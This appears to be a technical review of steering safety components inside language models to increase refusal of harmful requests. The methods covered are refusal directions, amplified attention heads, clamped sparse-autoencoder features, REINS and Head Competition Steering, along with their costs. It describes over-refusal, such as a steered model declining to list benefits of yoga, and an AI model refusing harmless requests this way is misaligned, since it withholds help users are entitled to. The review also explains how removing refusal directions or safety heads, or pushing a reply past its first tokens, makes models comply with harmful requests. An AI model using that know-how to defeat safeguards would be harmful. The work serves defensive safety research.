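# Steering safety components inside language models during generation: effects on harmful output, helpfulness and computing cost

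## How a language model refuses, and where its computation can be changed

Inference-time steering controls a language model by changing the internal values it computes, or its scores for the next piece of text, while it generates a reply. It leaves the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, unchanged, and an operator can apply it to one reply and not the next. Safety researchers usually use it to make a model refuse more harmful requests. They do this by changing safety components, which are internal parts that, when changed, affect how often the model produces harmful output. Steering requires access to the model's internals, so almost all the published evidence comes from open models, mostly with about 10 billion weights or fewer.

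### From a request to a reply

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Kwon, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention*, write the probability of a whole text as the product of these steps:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) ⋯ P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

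Suppose someone asks a chat model how to kill an opponent in a video game. The application first wraps the question in a chat template, a fixed set of markers that show where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. The model then turns each token into a vector, typically a list of a few thousand numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part and a second part called the MLP (multilayer perceptron), and each part adds its result to the vector already there. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, set this out in two lines, where x is the vector at one token position and Attn also draws on the positions before it:

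x̃ = x + Attn(x)

x_next = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

The running vector at each position is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all previous layers, and the channel through which layers pass information to one another. The numbers the model computes at a given layer and position are called its activations. The attention part of a layer consists of several attention heads, which work in parallel and each add their output to the stream. Heads copy information from one token position to another, while the MLP works on each position separately. So the name of the video game can affect the position where the reply begins only through attention heads.

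After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector at the last position into logits, one score z for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

*Please refuse to answer me!* (Qi, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives the first-token probabilities for a harmless gaming question that the open model Qwen3-8B refused. The likeliest token was "I" at 60.80%, followed by "As" (20.69%), "It" (16.11%), "Kill" (0.87%) and "Sure" (0.41%), so the model could have started an answer but was unlikely to. The ratio of two probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits, so the logit for "I" was higher than the logit for "Sure" by ln(60.80 / 0.41), or about 5.0.

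The program picks the most probable token, or draws one at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Each run is a forward pass. To avoid repeating work, the program keeps a KV cache, which stores two vectors, a key and a value, for every earlier token in every layer. The key determines how much an attention head draws on that token, and the value determines what it copies. The model can process a whole prompt in parallel, but it has to generate the reply one token at a time, which accounts for most of the waiting time. Kwon and colleagues put the cache at 800 KB per token for a model with 13 billion weights, or about 1.6 GB for 2,048 tokens. Since keys and values are computed from the residual stream, a change to the stream at one token can stay in the cache and influence every later token.

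### How models learn to refuse

A base model, trained only on general text, continues whatever text it is given. Developers then train it to refuse. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) describes the usual methods as supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate curated safe replies, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards it for replies that people prefer.

This training changes the opening of the reply most. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-2-7B-Chat 330 harmful instructions, and 96.1% of its replies began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". They also compared the next-token probabilities of chat models with those of their base models, using KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. On harmful answers, the probabilities differed far more over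 the first few tokens than over later ones.

In a further test that used only base models, Llama-2-7B gave harmful output for 68.6% of the instructions. When the researchers started its replies with a stock refusal phrase, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. A model without safety training can continue a refusal quite well once its reply begins with one, so safety training can achieve most of its effect by changing the first words of a reply.

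Qi, Panda and colleagues trace the pattern to the training data. People rarely write examples that begin by helping with a harmful request and then refuse. In RLHF, the model's own replies are scored, and once these start with refusals, the model rarely produces harmful continuations that could be penalized.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add a mathematical argument for why training on late tokens changes a model little. They assume that after some position in the reply, the base model already gives the correct next token a probability above 1 − ε. The gradient of its next-token distribution, which governs how much training can alter that distribution, is then smaller than C√(2ε), where C bounds how strongly the logits respond to the weights. With ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.14C. But the probabilities they measured in two Llama models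 levelled off much lower, and they defend values around 0.5 as high for open-ended text. At ε = 0.5 the bound is C, which is no constraint. They therefore present the measurements as support for a softer version of the assumption, and the argument explains the direction of the effect better than its size.

Training can make a model's safety behavior less shallow. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still treats shallowness as a known condition of current models, but its training method has the model assess a request before committing to a decision, and the safety-related change spreads over the whole assessment. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a method that makes the tokens of unsafe replies less likely well past the opening. Its score for this suppression at token positions 20 to 100, averaged over three models, was 9.0, compared with 3.3 for a standard preference-training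 method.

### Why some prompts still get through

If refusal depends on a reply's first few tokens, anything that moves the reply away from that opening removes much of the protection, and next-token prediction then continues the reply in the same direction. In experiments by Qi, Panda and colleagues, the share of harmful outputs from aligned models rose from near zero to over 50% once replies had departed from the usual refusal path. Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, describe the failure as a competition between the tendency to continue a text, learned in pretraining, and the tendency to refuse, learned in safety training.

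The standard measure of such failures is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test prompts to which a model gives harmful help. Deng and colleagues tested the unmodified LLaMA-2-7B-Chat under adversarial prompting on JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful instructions. GPT-4, acting as judge, labelled 26 of the 100 replies as meaningful harmful assistance, an ASR of 26%. Some researchers use the term only for tests that involve an attack. Qi, Panda and colleagues call the same ratio the harmfulness rate when there is no attack.

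The percentage depends on the judge and on how much of the reply is judged. Deng and colleagues stopped each reply after 32 tokens, while Arditi and colleagues allowed 512 and used a different classifier. Percentages from the two papers therefore can't be compared directly, and the 32-token limit misses anything a model does later in its reply.

A model writing a harmful reply can still carry internal signs that the reply is harmful. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) tested this by inserting, partway through a reply, the template markers that normally open the model's turn. A simple linear test on the activations at those markers could tell harmful replies from harmless ones, and did so more clearly the further the reply had gone. The signal was much weaker in the activations at the generated words. The signal at the markers could support a refusal, which is a good reason to work inside the model.

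### Adding, scaling and altering the logits

The most common intervention adds a vector to the residual stream at a chosen layer:

h′ = h + λr

Here h is the activation, r is a refusal direction and λ sets the strength. *AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual way to obtain r, which is to average the last-token activations over prompts that the model refuses, then subtract the same average over prompts that it answers. In its basic form, the method then adds the same r to the activations for every prompt.

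Activation scaling leaves the direction to the model and changes only the size of one component's contribution:

h′ = w · h

In this formula, h is the output of a component, for example one attention head. Deng and colleagues multiply this output by w before it is added to the residual stream. A w above 1 amplifies the head, w = 1 leaves it unchanged and w = 0 removes it. Because heads add their outputs to the stream, scaling a head by w is the same as adding (w − 1)h to the stream. This added vector varies with the prompt because h does. If a safety head contributes little on a harmless question, amplifying it should change little there, but experiments are needed to test whether safety heads do contribute little on such questions.

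It is also possible to leave the layers untouched and change the scores that come out of them:

z′ = z + α · Δz

The correction Δz is normally the difference between two sets of logits, one of which favors refusal more than the other, and α sets the correction's weight. In the video-game example, a correction that narrowed the gap between "I" and "Sure" by five points would have made the two equally likely. Head Competition Steering (Deng and colleagues, 2026) computes the difference by running the same model two extra times, with different heads amplified in each run.

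In *SafeDecoding*, an early related method, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) adjust token probabilities instead, using the formula p + α(p′ − p), where p comes from the original model and p′ from a copy with extra safety training. They apply it only to the first few tokens and warn that correcting every token could make replies too cautious and require too much computation.

SafeDecoding also blurs the line between steering and retraining, since someone has to fine-tune the second copy of the model. The distinction is still useful, because retraining changes the weights and so affects every later request until someone changes them again. A system prompt, a standing instruction that the operator places before the user's message, changes only the text that the model reads. Qi, Lyu and colleagues found that system prompts stressing safety made Qwen3-8B refuse more harmless questions, though never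 all of them.

Filters operate outside the model. They check the request or the finished reply, for instance by matching keywords or using a language model to detect harmful text. They can block a reply but don't affect how the model generates it.

### Where the methods came from

Activation steering in its present form dates from 2023. Researchers had already changed models' activations using a separate classifier in 2020 and vectors found by numerical optimisation in 2022. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) showed that subtraction could be enough to find a useful vector. The researchers ran a model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and took the difference between the activations at one layer. They multiplied this difference by a coefficient and added it to the model's activations while it processed a new prompt.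 GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion weights) wrote about weddings more than 90% of the time when a wedding vector was added at the best layer, against about 2% without it.

In June 2024 Arditi and colleagues applied the same idea to refusal in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. They averaged activations separately over 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, then took the difference between the two averages at every layer and at each template position after the instruction. They used separate validation prompts to choose the most effective of these difference vectors. Removing that single direction sharply reduced refusal of harmful requests, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list three physical benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

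Both papers are now dated, because their models are old and later work disputes that one direction fully explains refusal. *Minionese* (2026) reviews evidence for families of refusal directions, and *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) finds different directions for different categories of refusal.

### Three possible costs

The yoga answer is an example of over-refusal, where a model refuses a harmless request. This is the most obvious risk of pushing a model towards caution. Steering may also damage abilities unrelated to safety, and Sheng and colleagues report that adding a refusal vector to every prompt lowers performance on ordinary tasks. Steering also slows generation. In *EasySteer*, Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025) measured a drop from 67.76 to 60.61 tokens per second on a model with 1.5 billion weights when a vector was added at just one layer. Methods that need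 several forward passes for each token require far more computation.

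## What counts as a safety component

Calling an attention head or a direction a safety component is a causal claim, and the evidence researchers give for it varies widely in strength. They may only observe a correlation, where the part responds differently to harmful and harmless prompts. They may also remove the part and find that the model refuses less, or amplify it and find that the model helps less with harmful requests. Steering for safety depends on the amplification result, which neither a correlation nor a removal test establishes.

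### Correlation, removal and amplification

A model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested three chat models with 7 to 8 billion weights. They compared the activations at the last token of the user's instruction with the averages for harmful and harmless instructions. For most of the harmful instructions that the models answered, the activations were still closer to the harmful average. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) similarly reports that harm-related features in the middle layers stay substantially active when adversarial prompts get past refusal.

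*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) shows that the signals for harm and refusal can differ greatly in a multilingual model. The gap between harmful and harmless prompts was widest at layer 9, at 0.95 standard deviations. The change in the residual stream that accompanied a refusal had a cosine with the harm direction of at most 0.10, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. This change grew with depth, from a length of 2.2 at layer 4 to 81.7 at layer 18. When the researchers added the harm direction at layer 10 during a single forward pass, the effect on refusal tokens faded before the output, so amplifying that direction because it tracked harm would have achieved little.

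In other models, a harm direction does control refusal. When Zhao and colleagues added their harm direction to harmless instructions, Llama-3-8B refused up to 94% of them, compared with 100% for a refusal direction. In Llama 2 and Qwen2, the harm direction produced far fewer refusals than the refusal direction. Correlation is therefore a reasonable way to find candidates, but researchers have to test the intervention on each model.

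Removal is an intervention, though it answers a different question from amplification. *SafeSeek* (2026) sets out a widely used removal score for heads, called Ships (Safety Head Importance Score):

Ships(h) = average over harmful prompts x of max(0, P(refusal | x) − P(refusal | x, h removed))

If removing a head lowers the probability of refusal by 20 percentage points on every prompt, the head scores 0.2. The score does not measure what happens when the head's output is doubled. Amplifying a head that the model relies on may add nothing, because the head may already contribute as much as it usefully can. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) points out that language models can self-repair, meaning that other parts compensate for a missing one, so a head can look unimportant when removed and still have a strong effect when amplified. The same paper warns that removing many heads can make text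 generation collapse, in which case a fall in refusals could reflect general damage.

### How Deng and colleagues found their heads

Deng and colleagues, whose Head Competition Steering amplifies selected heads, used removal to decide which heads to select. They began with two versions of each harmful request, a clean one that the model refuses and an adversarial one that it answers. To find the heads responsible for the difference, they used path patching, which copies one head's output from one run into the other while holding the rest of the network fixed. They measured the effect on the next-token probabilities with KL divergence:

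KL(P ‖ Q) = Σᵢ Pᵢ ln(Pᵢ / Qᵢ)

The score for a head is then

Δ = KL(P_clean ‖ P_corrupted) − KL(P_clean ‖ P_patched)

where "corrupted" refers to the adversarial version. The first term is the whole shift that the adversarial version causes, and the second is the shift that remains after patching. Suppose the whole shift is 2.0 and patching one head reduces it to 1.5. Then Δ is 0.5, and the patch has undone a quarter of the shift. Deng and colleagues read a large positive Δ in this way, as a sign that the patch moved the model back toward refusal.

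The paper defines the patched run as the clean run with one head's output taken from the adversarial run, which doesn't fit that reading. Under this definition, an irrelevant head would leave the clean probabilities unchanged, so the second term would be close to zero and Δ would be close to its maximum of 2.0. A head that carried the attack would score lower. The reading works if the patched run is the adversarial run with one head's output taken from the clean run. The definition may have the two runs reversed, since the paper reports that most heads produced only minor changes and a few stood out, but anyone repeating the work would have to settle this first.

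In LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, the heads with the highest scores, averaged over 100 samples, were mainly in layers 15–17 and 25–27. A high score shows that a head matters, but not whether it promotes refusal or compliance. So the researchers took the ten highest-scoring heads, set each one's output to zero, and measured the attack success rate (ASR) under adversarial prompting. They called a head a safety head if the ASR rose, and a continuation head if the ASR fell, because they thought the latter kind promoted continuing the text. For example, head 7 in layer 27 was a safety head, and head 17 in layer 13 was a continuation head.

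They then removed up to three heads of each type, and as a control removed randomly chosen heads, averaging over three random groups. These are the ASRs with three heads removed:

| Test set | Unmodified model | Without 3 safety heads | Without 3 continuation heads | Without 3 random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench (520 prompts) | 16.0% | 34.0% | 11.2% | 15.6% |
| JailbreakBench (100 prompts) | 26.0% | 38.0% | 20.0% | 25.0% |
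| MaliciousInstruct (100 prompts) | 58.0% | 75.0% | 44.0% | 58.0% |

The random control rules out the simplest objection, that removing any few heads weakens refusal. On AdvBench, removing the three safety heads produced about 94 more harmful replies, far too many to be due to chance. Smaller differences are less reliable. For example, removing a single safety head raised the JailbreakBench figure from 26% to 28%, a difference of two prompts.

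The control could be more demanding, because the selected heads had already scored highly for their influence on the output, while most random heads would have little influence on anything. Removing equally influential heads from the same layers would better test whether the selected heads are specific to safety. Deng and colleagues also classified the heads by their effect on the same three test sets in the table, so the effects may be somewhat smaller on new prompts.

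The labels also depend on the test. A head counts as a continuation head if removing it lowers harmful compliance under one family of adversarial prompts, whether or not it helps the model continue ordinary text. Deng and colleagues leave open whether the same competition between heads explains other attacks. For the attack they studied, strengthening the safety heads in LLaMA lowered the attack success rate (ASR) on all three sets, which agrees with the removal results.

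### Recognizing harm and carrying out a refusal

A safety head could reduce harmful output by helping the model recognize a harmful request, or by making the model more likely to refuse once it has recognized one. Zhao and colleagues found that activations at the last token of the instruction grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful, while those at the last token of the chat template, just before the reply, grouped mainly by whether the model would refuse. In Llama 2, the directions computed at the two positions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

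The harmfulness and refusal directions can both produce refusals, so Zhao and colleagues needed a task in which the two would have opposite effects. They gave the model a request such as "how to kill the lights in my room?" and asked whether the request could cause harm, with "Certainly" or "No" as the possible answers. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". A model steered toward refusal can therefore still judge a request harmless.

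Deng and colleagues asked their two models a similar question and told them to answer with one word, "Yes" if the request was illegal or harmful and "No" otherwise. They scaled the safety heads by w and recorded how often the models identified a request as harmful. The requests were 520 harmful prompts from AdvBench and 1,000 harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions.

| Scaling factor w | LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, harmful prompts | LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, harmless prompts | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, harmful prompts | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, harmless prompts |
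|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (heads removed) | 51.5% | 0.2% | 97.1% | 0.0% |
| 1 (unmodified) | 89.0% | 0.2% | 97.1% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 93.1% | 0.4% | 96.9% | 0.0% |
| 3 | 94.6% | 1.0% | 92.9% | 0.0% |
| 4 | 95.2% | 1.6% | 57.1% | 0.0% |
| 5 | 96.2% | 2.0% | 44.6% | 0.0% |

The researchers conclude that the safety heads do different jobs in LLaMA and Qwen. They think the heads in LLaMA mainly support recognition, since detection falls sharply without them and rises as they get stronger. They think the heads in Qwen mainly drive refusal, so amplifying them too much makes the model reject the harmful prompt instead of classifying it.

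For LLaMA, the removal result is strong evidence that the heads help with recognition. The amplification result is weaker than it looks, because "Yes" became more common for both kinds of prompt. Between w = 1 and w = 5 the model caught about 37 more harmful prompts and wrongly flagged about 18 more harmless ones. Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell two classes apart from a general readiness to say "Yes":

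d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a rate into standard deviations of a normal distribution, and a higher d′ means better discrimination. LLaMA's d′ is about 2.9 at w = 0, 4.1 at w = 1 and 3.8 at w = 5. With only two false alarms at w = 1, the small decline from w = 1 to w = 5 means little, but there is no sign that amplification improved discrimination. Amplification seems instead to lower the model's threshold for calling something harmful. That can still make a model safer, but it also leads the model to treat more harmless requests as dangerous.

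The most informative result for Qwen is that detection stays at 97.1% at w = 0, when the safety heads are removed. The model can therefore recognize harm in these prompts without them, which fits the view that these heads serve refusal. The collapse at w = 4 and w = 5 is harder to interpret, because strong scaling may just disrupt the answer format. The measure counts only replies that identify the prompt as harmful, so a plain "No", a refusal written as a full sentence and a garbled reply would all lower it. Deng and colleagues don't report how many replies were of each type.

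Full-sentence refusals would support their explanation, while garbled replies would suggest general disruption. A plain "No" could mean the model had changed its judgment, or only that the heads favor words used in refusing, as the refusal direction did in the experiment by Zhao and colleagues. Reversing the answers, so that "No" means harmful, would help distinguish these two possibilities. The steady 0% on harmless prompts doesn't help, because a refusal or a garbled reply would also count as no alarm.

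For anyone choosing a scaling factor, the uncertainty matters most above w = 3, the value that Deng and colleagues use in Head Competition Steering. Qwen's detection had fallen by 4.2 points at w = 3 and by 40 points one step higher.

### One refusal direction or many

The same difference between adding and removing appears in the dispute over whether refusal has a single direction. Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that one direction could both induce refusal when added and suppress it when removed. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, from February 2026, computed eleven directions from different categories, including hate speech, unqualified professional advice, requests beyond the model's abilities and questions too incomplete to answer. The cosines between them were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were nearly perpendicular.

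Adding any of the eleven directions had much the same effect. Steered at the reported strength, Gemma-2-9B refused 92–100% of the prompts it should refuse and 93–100% of the harmless ones. Differences between directions would be hard to see when the model refuses almost everything, but the paper reports broadly the same trade-off at weaker settings. The wording of the refusals did vary. Directions from requests that treat the model as a person produced reminders that it isn't human, and directions from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion.

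Adding the main safety direction raised refusal of the target prompts to at least 94% in all three models. But on the mixed test set, removing it turned only 1.8% of Gemma's refusals, 14.1% of Llama 3's and 12.5% of Qwen's into answers. Removing a direction common to all the categories did so for 69.5% to 87.1% of refusals. A researcher who tested only removal would have discarded a direction that was highly effective when added.

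The paper uses sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break an activation down into many features, few of which are active at once, to explain why adding different directions has similar effects. A small core of features appeared across the refusal categories, and a larger number were specific to particular subjects or styles. Averaging the directions of ten refusal features was enough to reproduce the steering effect, while randomly chosen features had much weaker effects.

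Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, took up the question in October 2026 by asking how many directions are needed for reliable control. They extracted sets of one, two, three and five directions and tested adding and removing separately. With k directions as the rows of a matrix V, the interventions are

h′ = h + Vᵀα

h′ = (I − P)h

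where α holds a strength for each direction and P projects an activation onto the space that the directions span. They called a behavior one-dimensional if a single direction could both induce and suppress it and further directions added little. Replies counted as successes only if they were coherent.

Refusal that comes from safety training passed this test in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. Different extraction methods found distinct directions that worked about equally well, so "one-dimensional" here means that any one of several directions is enough. Refusal in general contexts, such as declining to explain nuclear fission because an instruction says to refuse everything, did not pass even with five directions. Removing them had little effect in Llama, while in Qwen it changed the behavior but also damaged coherence.

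The two papers mostly agree about adding safety directions but differ about removing a single one. Removal worked well for Wang and colleagues but poorly on the February paper's mixed test set, which included incomplete and unanswerable requests. The February paper found that removing the safety direction suppressed safety refusals much more than refusals of these other requests, which probably explains part of the difference.

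These results suggest that one well-chosen direction is enough to raise refusal, and that using more is unlikely to help much. Wang and colleagues tested adding directions on 50 harmless questions, where success meant coherently refusing something the model should have answered, so the results don't show that amplification increases refusal of requests the model should refuse. Their failure to control general refusal was largely a failure to remove it, so how well it can be amplified remains an open question.

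Another reason to expect side effects is that safety refusals and refusals for lack of knowledge can have similar directions inside a model. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, compared the two using 213 matched sets of prompts. A request for a phone number, for instance, might name a fictional person in one version and a real private individual in another. The two refusal directions had a peak cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 across six models, and differences in the reasons for refusing became pronounced only in the last layers. Adding either direction generally made models refuse more of the prompts they had answered, strongly in the Llama model and less so in Gemma. Amplifying the shared part to make a model safer may therefore also make it say more often that it doesn't know.

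### Refusal in reasoning models

Most of these results come from chat models that begin their answer immediately. Reasoning models first write intermediate text called a chain of thought, and a decision to refuse can form anywhere in it. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, tested four open reasoning models on 1,946 prompts. For each prompt, they generated five chains of thought and then five final replies from each chain. They scored each reply from 0 for refusal to 1 for full compliance.

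In all four models, replies varied substantially less within one chain than across all five, so the prompt alone did not determine the outcome. In GPT-OSS-20B, the average standard deviation within a chain was just 0.003. The researchers then took prompts where the chain affected the outcome and regenerated replies from successive points in the chain. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a smaller model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, the outcome was often fixed after the first sentence, while in GPT-OSS-20B it settled more gradually. The models differ in both size and training, so the cause of this difference is uncertain.

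A single direction also described refusal less well in these models. Removing one increased harmful compliance in all four, but less reliably than in ordinary chat models. It also typically reduced scores on harmless reasoning benchmarks by 5–30% in relative terms, so a score of 80% would fall to between 76% and 56%. Yamaguchi and colleagues didn't test adding the direction to strengthen refusal, so their result is a reason to watch for side effects but doesn't show whether adding it would help.

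Searches for individual heads don't yield a simple rule for where to intervene either. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) looked for heads that attend strongly to an empty reasoning section when the prompt is harmful, and confirmed by intervening on them that they support refusal. The most influential heads were in the lower layers, whereas Deng and colleagues found theirs in the middle and late layers. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* identifies heads that suppress refusal in reasoning models, and tests removing a small share of them as a remedy. Weakening the parts of these models that oppose refusal may be an alternative to amplifying those that support it.

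Steering that starts with the visible answer may come too late if the chain of thought has already determined the outcome. Steering throughout the chain of thought, however, affects the model's entire reasoning process.

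## Amplifying safety components at each decoding step

The simplest way to amplify a safety head is to multiply its output by a fixed factor w during the ordinary forward pass, at every token. Deng and colleagues did this in LLaMA-2-7B-Chat with one, two and three of the safety heads they had identified by removal. With w = 5, the attack success rate (ASR) under adversarial prompting changed as follows:

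| Test set | Unmodified model | 1 safety head amplified | 2 heads | 3 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench (520 prompts) | 16.0% | 11.7% | 4.8% | 4.4% |
| JailbreakBench (100 prompts) | 26.0% | 21.0% | 14.0% | 16.0% |
| MaliciousInstruct (100 prompts) | 58.0% | 41.0% | 25.0% | 16.0% |

On MaliciousInstruct, amplifying a single head out of 1,024 cut the number of harmful replies from 58 to 41. The third head also helped there but made almost no difference elsewhere, lowering the ASR by 0.4 points on AdvBench and raising it by 2 points on JailbreakBench, or about two prompts in each case. Deng and colleagues suggest that the heads interact nonlinearly, but a difference of two prompts is too small to need much explanation. For an individual head, increasing the strength w beyond 4 did not lower the ASR further. Amplifying continuation heads raised the ASR on all three sets.

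Amplification may work because adversarial prompts weaken the safety heads without fully disabling them. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) reports that, in Llama-3 and Qwen models, the eight most safety-critical heads had less combined influence on adversarial versions of harmful prompts than on the plain versions. Multiplying a head's output can restore some of the lost effect if the head still responds weakly to the harmful request, but it does little if the prompt bypasses the head altogether. The LLaMA-2 results are consistent with the heads still responding weakly, at least for the one family of adversarial prompts tested.

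Researchers can also amplify a head's attention to specific text rather than the head's output. *LongGuard* (2026) tests this in guard models, which classify text as safe or unsafe and can miss a harmful passage in a long document. The test multiplied selected heads' attention to the harmful passage by 2, 4 or 8, then rescaled each head's attention to total 1. A head that gave the passage 5% of its attention would give it about 17% after a fourfold increase. The same change to an equal number of random heads produced no comparable gain. The test requires knowing where the harmful passage is, so it is more useful as evidence about what the heads do than as a defense.

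### Scaling a head compared with adding a direction

Scaling an attention head changes the residual stream more when the head is already active, while adding a refusal direction for every prompt changes it by the same amount whether or not the model has detected anything harmful.

The steered models in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* refused harmful and harmless requests alike, even though the researchers had chosen the steering strengths partly to limit refusals of harmless ones. The models should have refused half of the test requests and answered the other half. Each unsteered model was right 50% of the time, and adding a steering direction left accuracy between 47.5% and 53.5%.

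Deng and colleagues did not measure how often a model with scaled heads refuses ordinary requests, so it is not known whether head scaling does better.

### Amplifying features from a sparse autoencoder

The features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) are smaller units to amplify than a whole attention head. The SAE's encoder turns an activation h into a list of feature values z, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds h approximately as a weighted sum of feature vectors:

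h ≈ b + Σⱼ zⱼdⱼ

Here dⱼ is the vector for feature j and b is a constant. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with 24,576 features, of which 32 could be active at once, on the activations after the sixth layer of Phi-3 Mini, a small chat model. They had the model refuse one typical harmful request and collected the features that were active on at least two tokens of the refusal, which gave fewer than 100 candidates. They then raised candidates to a high value on 250 test prompts and kept the feature that increased refusal most consistently.

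Setting a feature to a fixed value c is known as clamping. O'Brien and colleagues added back the part of h that the SAE could not reconstruct, so clamping changes the activation only along the feature's own vector:

h′ = h + (c − zⱼ)dⱼ

On a harmless prompt where the feature is inactive, zⱼ is 0 and clamping applies the full push. The push is smaller when the model is already refusing, because zⱼ is higher. Clamping therefore pushes hardest when the model shows the least sign of refusing, which is the opposite of head scaling.

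The results were consistent with this formula. On the WildGuard test set, the unsteered model refused 58.3% of unsafe prompts and 6.0% of safe ones. With the feature clamped at 10, the rates were 90.7% and 40.6%, and at 12 they were 96.0% and 68.4%. Raising the clamp from 10 to 12 therefore increased refusals by about 5 points on unsafe prompts and about 28 points on safe ones. Clamping also lowered scores on general knowledge and mathematics.

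O'Brien and colleagues compared clamping with a system prompt that told the model to consider safety before answering. Against multi-turn attacks, the average attack success rate (ASR) was 55.9% for the unsteered model, 32.6% with the stronger clamp and 29.4% with the system prompt. The system prompt raised the refusal rate for unsafe WildGuard prompts less than clamping did, to 69.5%, but the model also refused far fewer safe prompts (18.1%) than it did with clamping.

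Using more features does not solve the problem. The ten-feature directions from *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* reached at most 56% accuracy on the same evenly split test set. The worst direction, built from crime-related prompts, made Llama refuse 59% of harmful requests and 98% of harmless ones.

### Amplifying refusal while suppressing compliance

Amplifying refusal features leaves in place whatever is pushing the model to answer. Ding, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *REINS*, tested whether working on both sides helps. They used Qwen3.5-4B-Base, a recent model without chat training, and a benchmark of disguised harmful requests. They also sorted the replies into four outcomes instead of counting only the harmful ones:

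| Intervention | Harmful reply | Coherent refusal | Other safe reply | Collapsed output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 3.7% | 5.7% | 0.3% |
| Random features | 90.4% | 3.3% | 5.3% | 1.0% |
| Refusal features amplified | 65.0% | 2.3% | 13.7% | 19.0% |
| REINS | 26.3% | 63.7% | 7.3% | 2.7% |

Amplifying refusal features, the approach of O'Brien and colleagues, lowered the share of harmful outputs by about 25 percentage points without adding any refusals. Most of the drop came from outputs collapsing into degenerate text. If a study had reported only the attack success rate (ASR), the result would have looked like a clear improvement in safety.

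REINS first lets the unsteered model begin a reply. It multiplies each feature's activation by the gradient to estimate how much the feature supported that opening, then sets the features with the highest estimates to zero throughout the steered reply. REINS also raises the activations of refusal features, but only for the first few tokens. It selects these features in a separate calibration on 16 pairs of refusal instructions and answers, choosing those that are more active in refusals than in either neutral or harmful answers.

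Ding and colleagues also tested the two parts separately. Suppression alone reduced harmful replies, but often replaced them with safe text that did not explicitly refuse. Amplification alone, with their own refusal features, increased refusals but left many harmful replies. Only the combination produced both few harmful replies and many refusals. The 90.3% starting rate is unusually high because they revised the benchmark's prompts until this same model answered more of them. On three standard test sets, the unsteered model gave harmful replies to roughly half the prompts, and REINS again reduced harmful replies mainly by producing refusals. It also changed output on many harmless prompts, so Ding and colleagues added a gate that switches it on only when needed.

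### How Head Competition Steering works

Head Competition Steering (HCS), the method of Deng and colleagues, also works on both sides, but it uses attention heads and combines their effects in the logits. To choose each token, the program runs the same model three times on the same text:

1. The base run changes nothing and gives the logits z_base.
2. The safety run multiplies the outputs of the safety heads by w and gives z_safety.
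3. The continuation run multiplies the outputs of the continuation heads by the same w and gives z_cont.

The program then combines the three sets of logits:

z_HCS = z_base + α(z_safety − z_cont)

It picks the token with the highest combined score, appends it to the text and starts again with three new runs. The coefficient α weights the difference between the safety and continuation runs. Deng and colleagues used w = 3 throughout.

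Suppose only two tokens are possible, one that begins a refusal and one that begins a harmful answer. The logits here are invented:

| Run | Refusal token | Compliance token |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 2 | 3 |
| Safety heads amplified | 3 | 2 |
| Continuation heads amplified | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| HCS with α = 2 | 2 + 2(3 − 1.5) = 5 | 3 + 2(2 − 3.5) = 0 |

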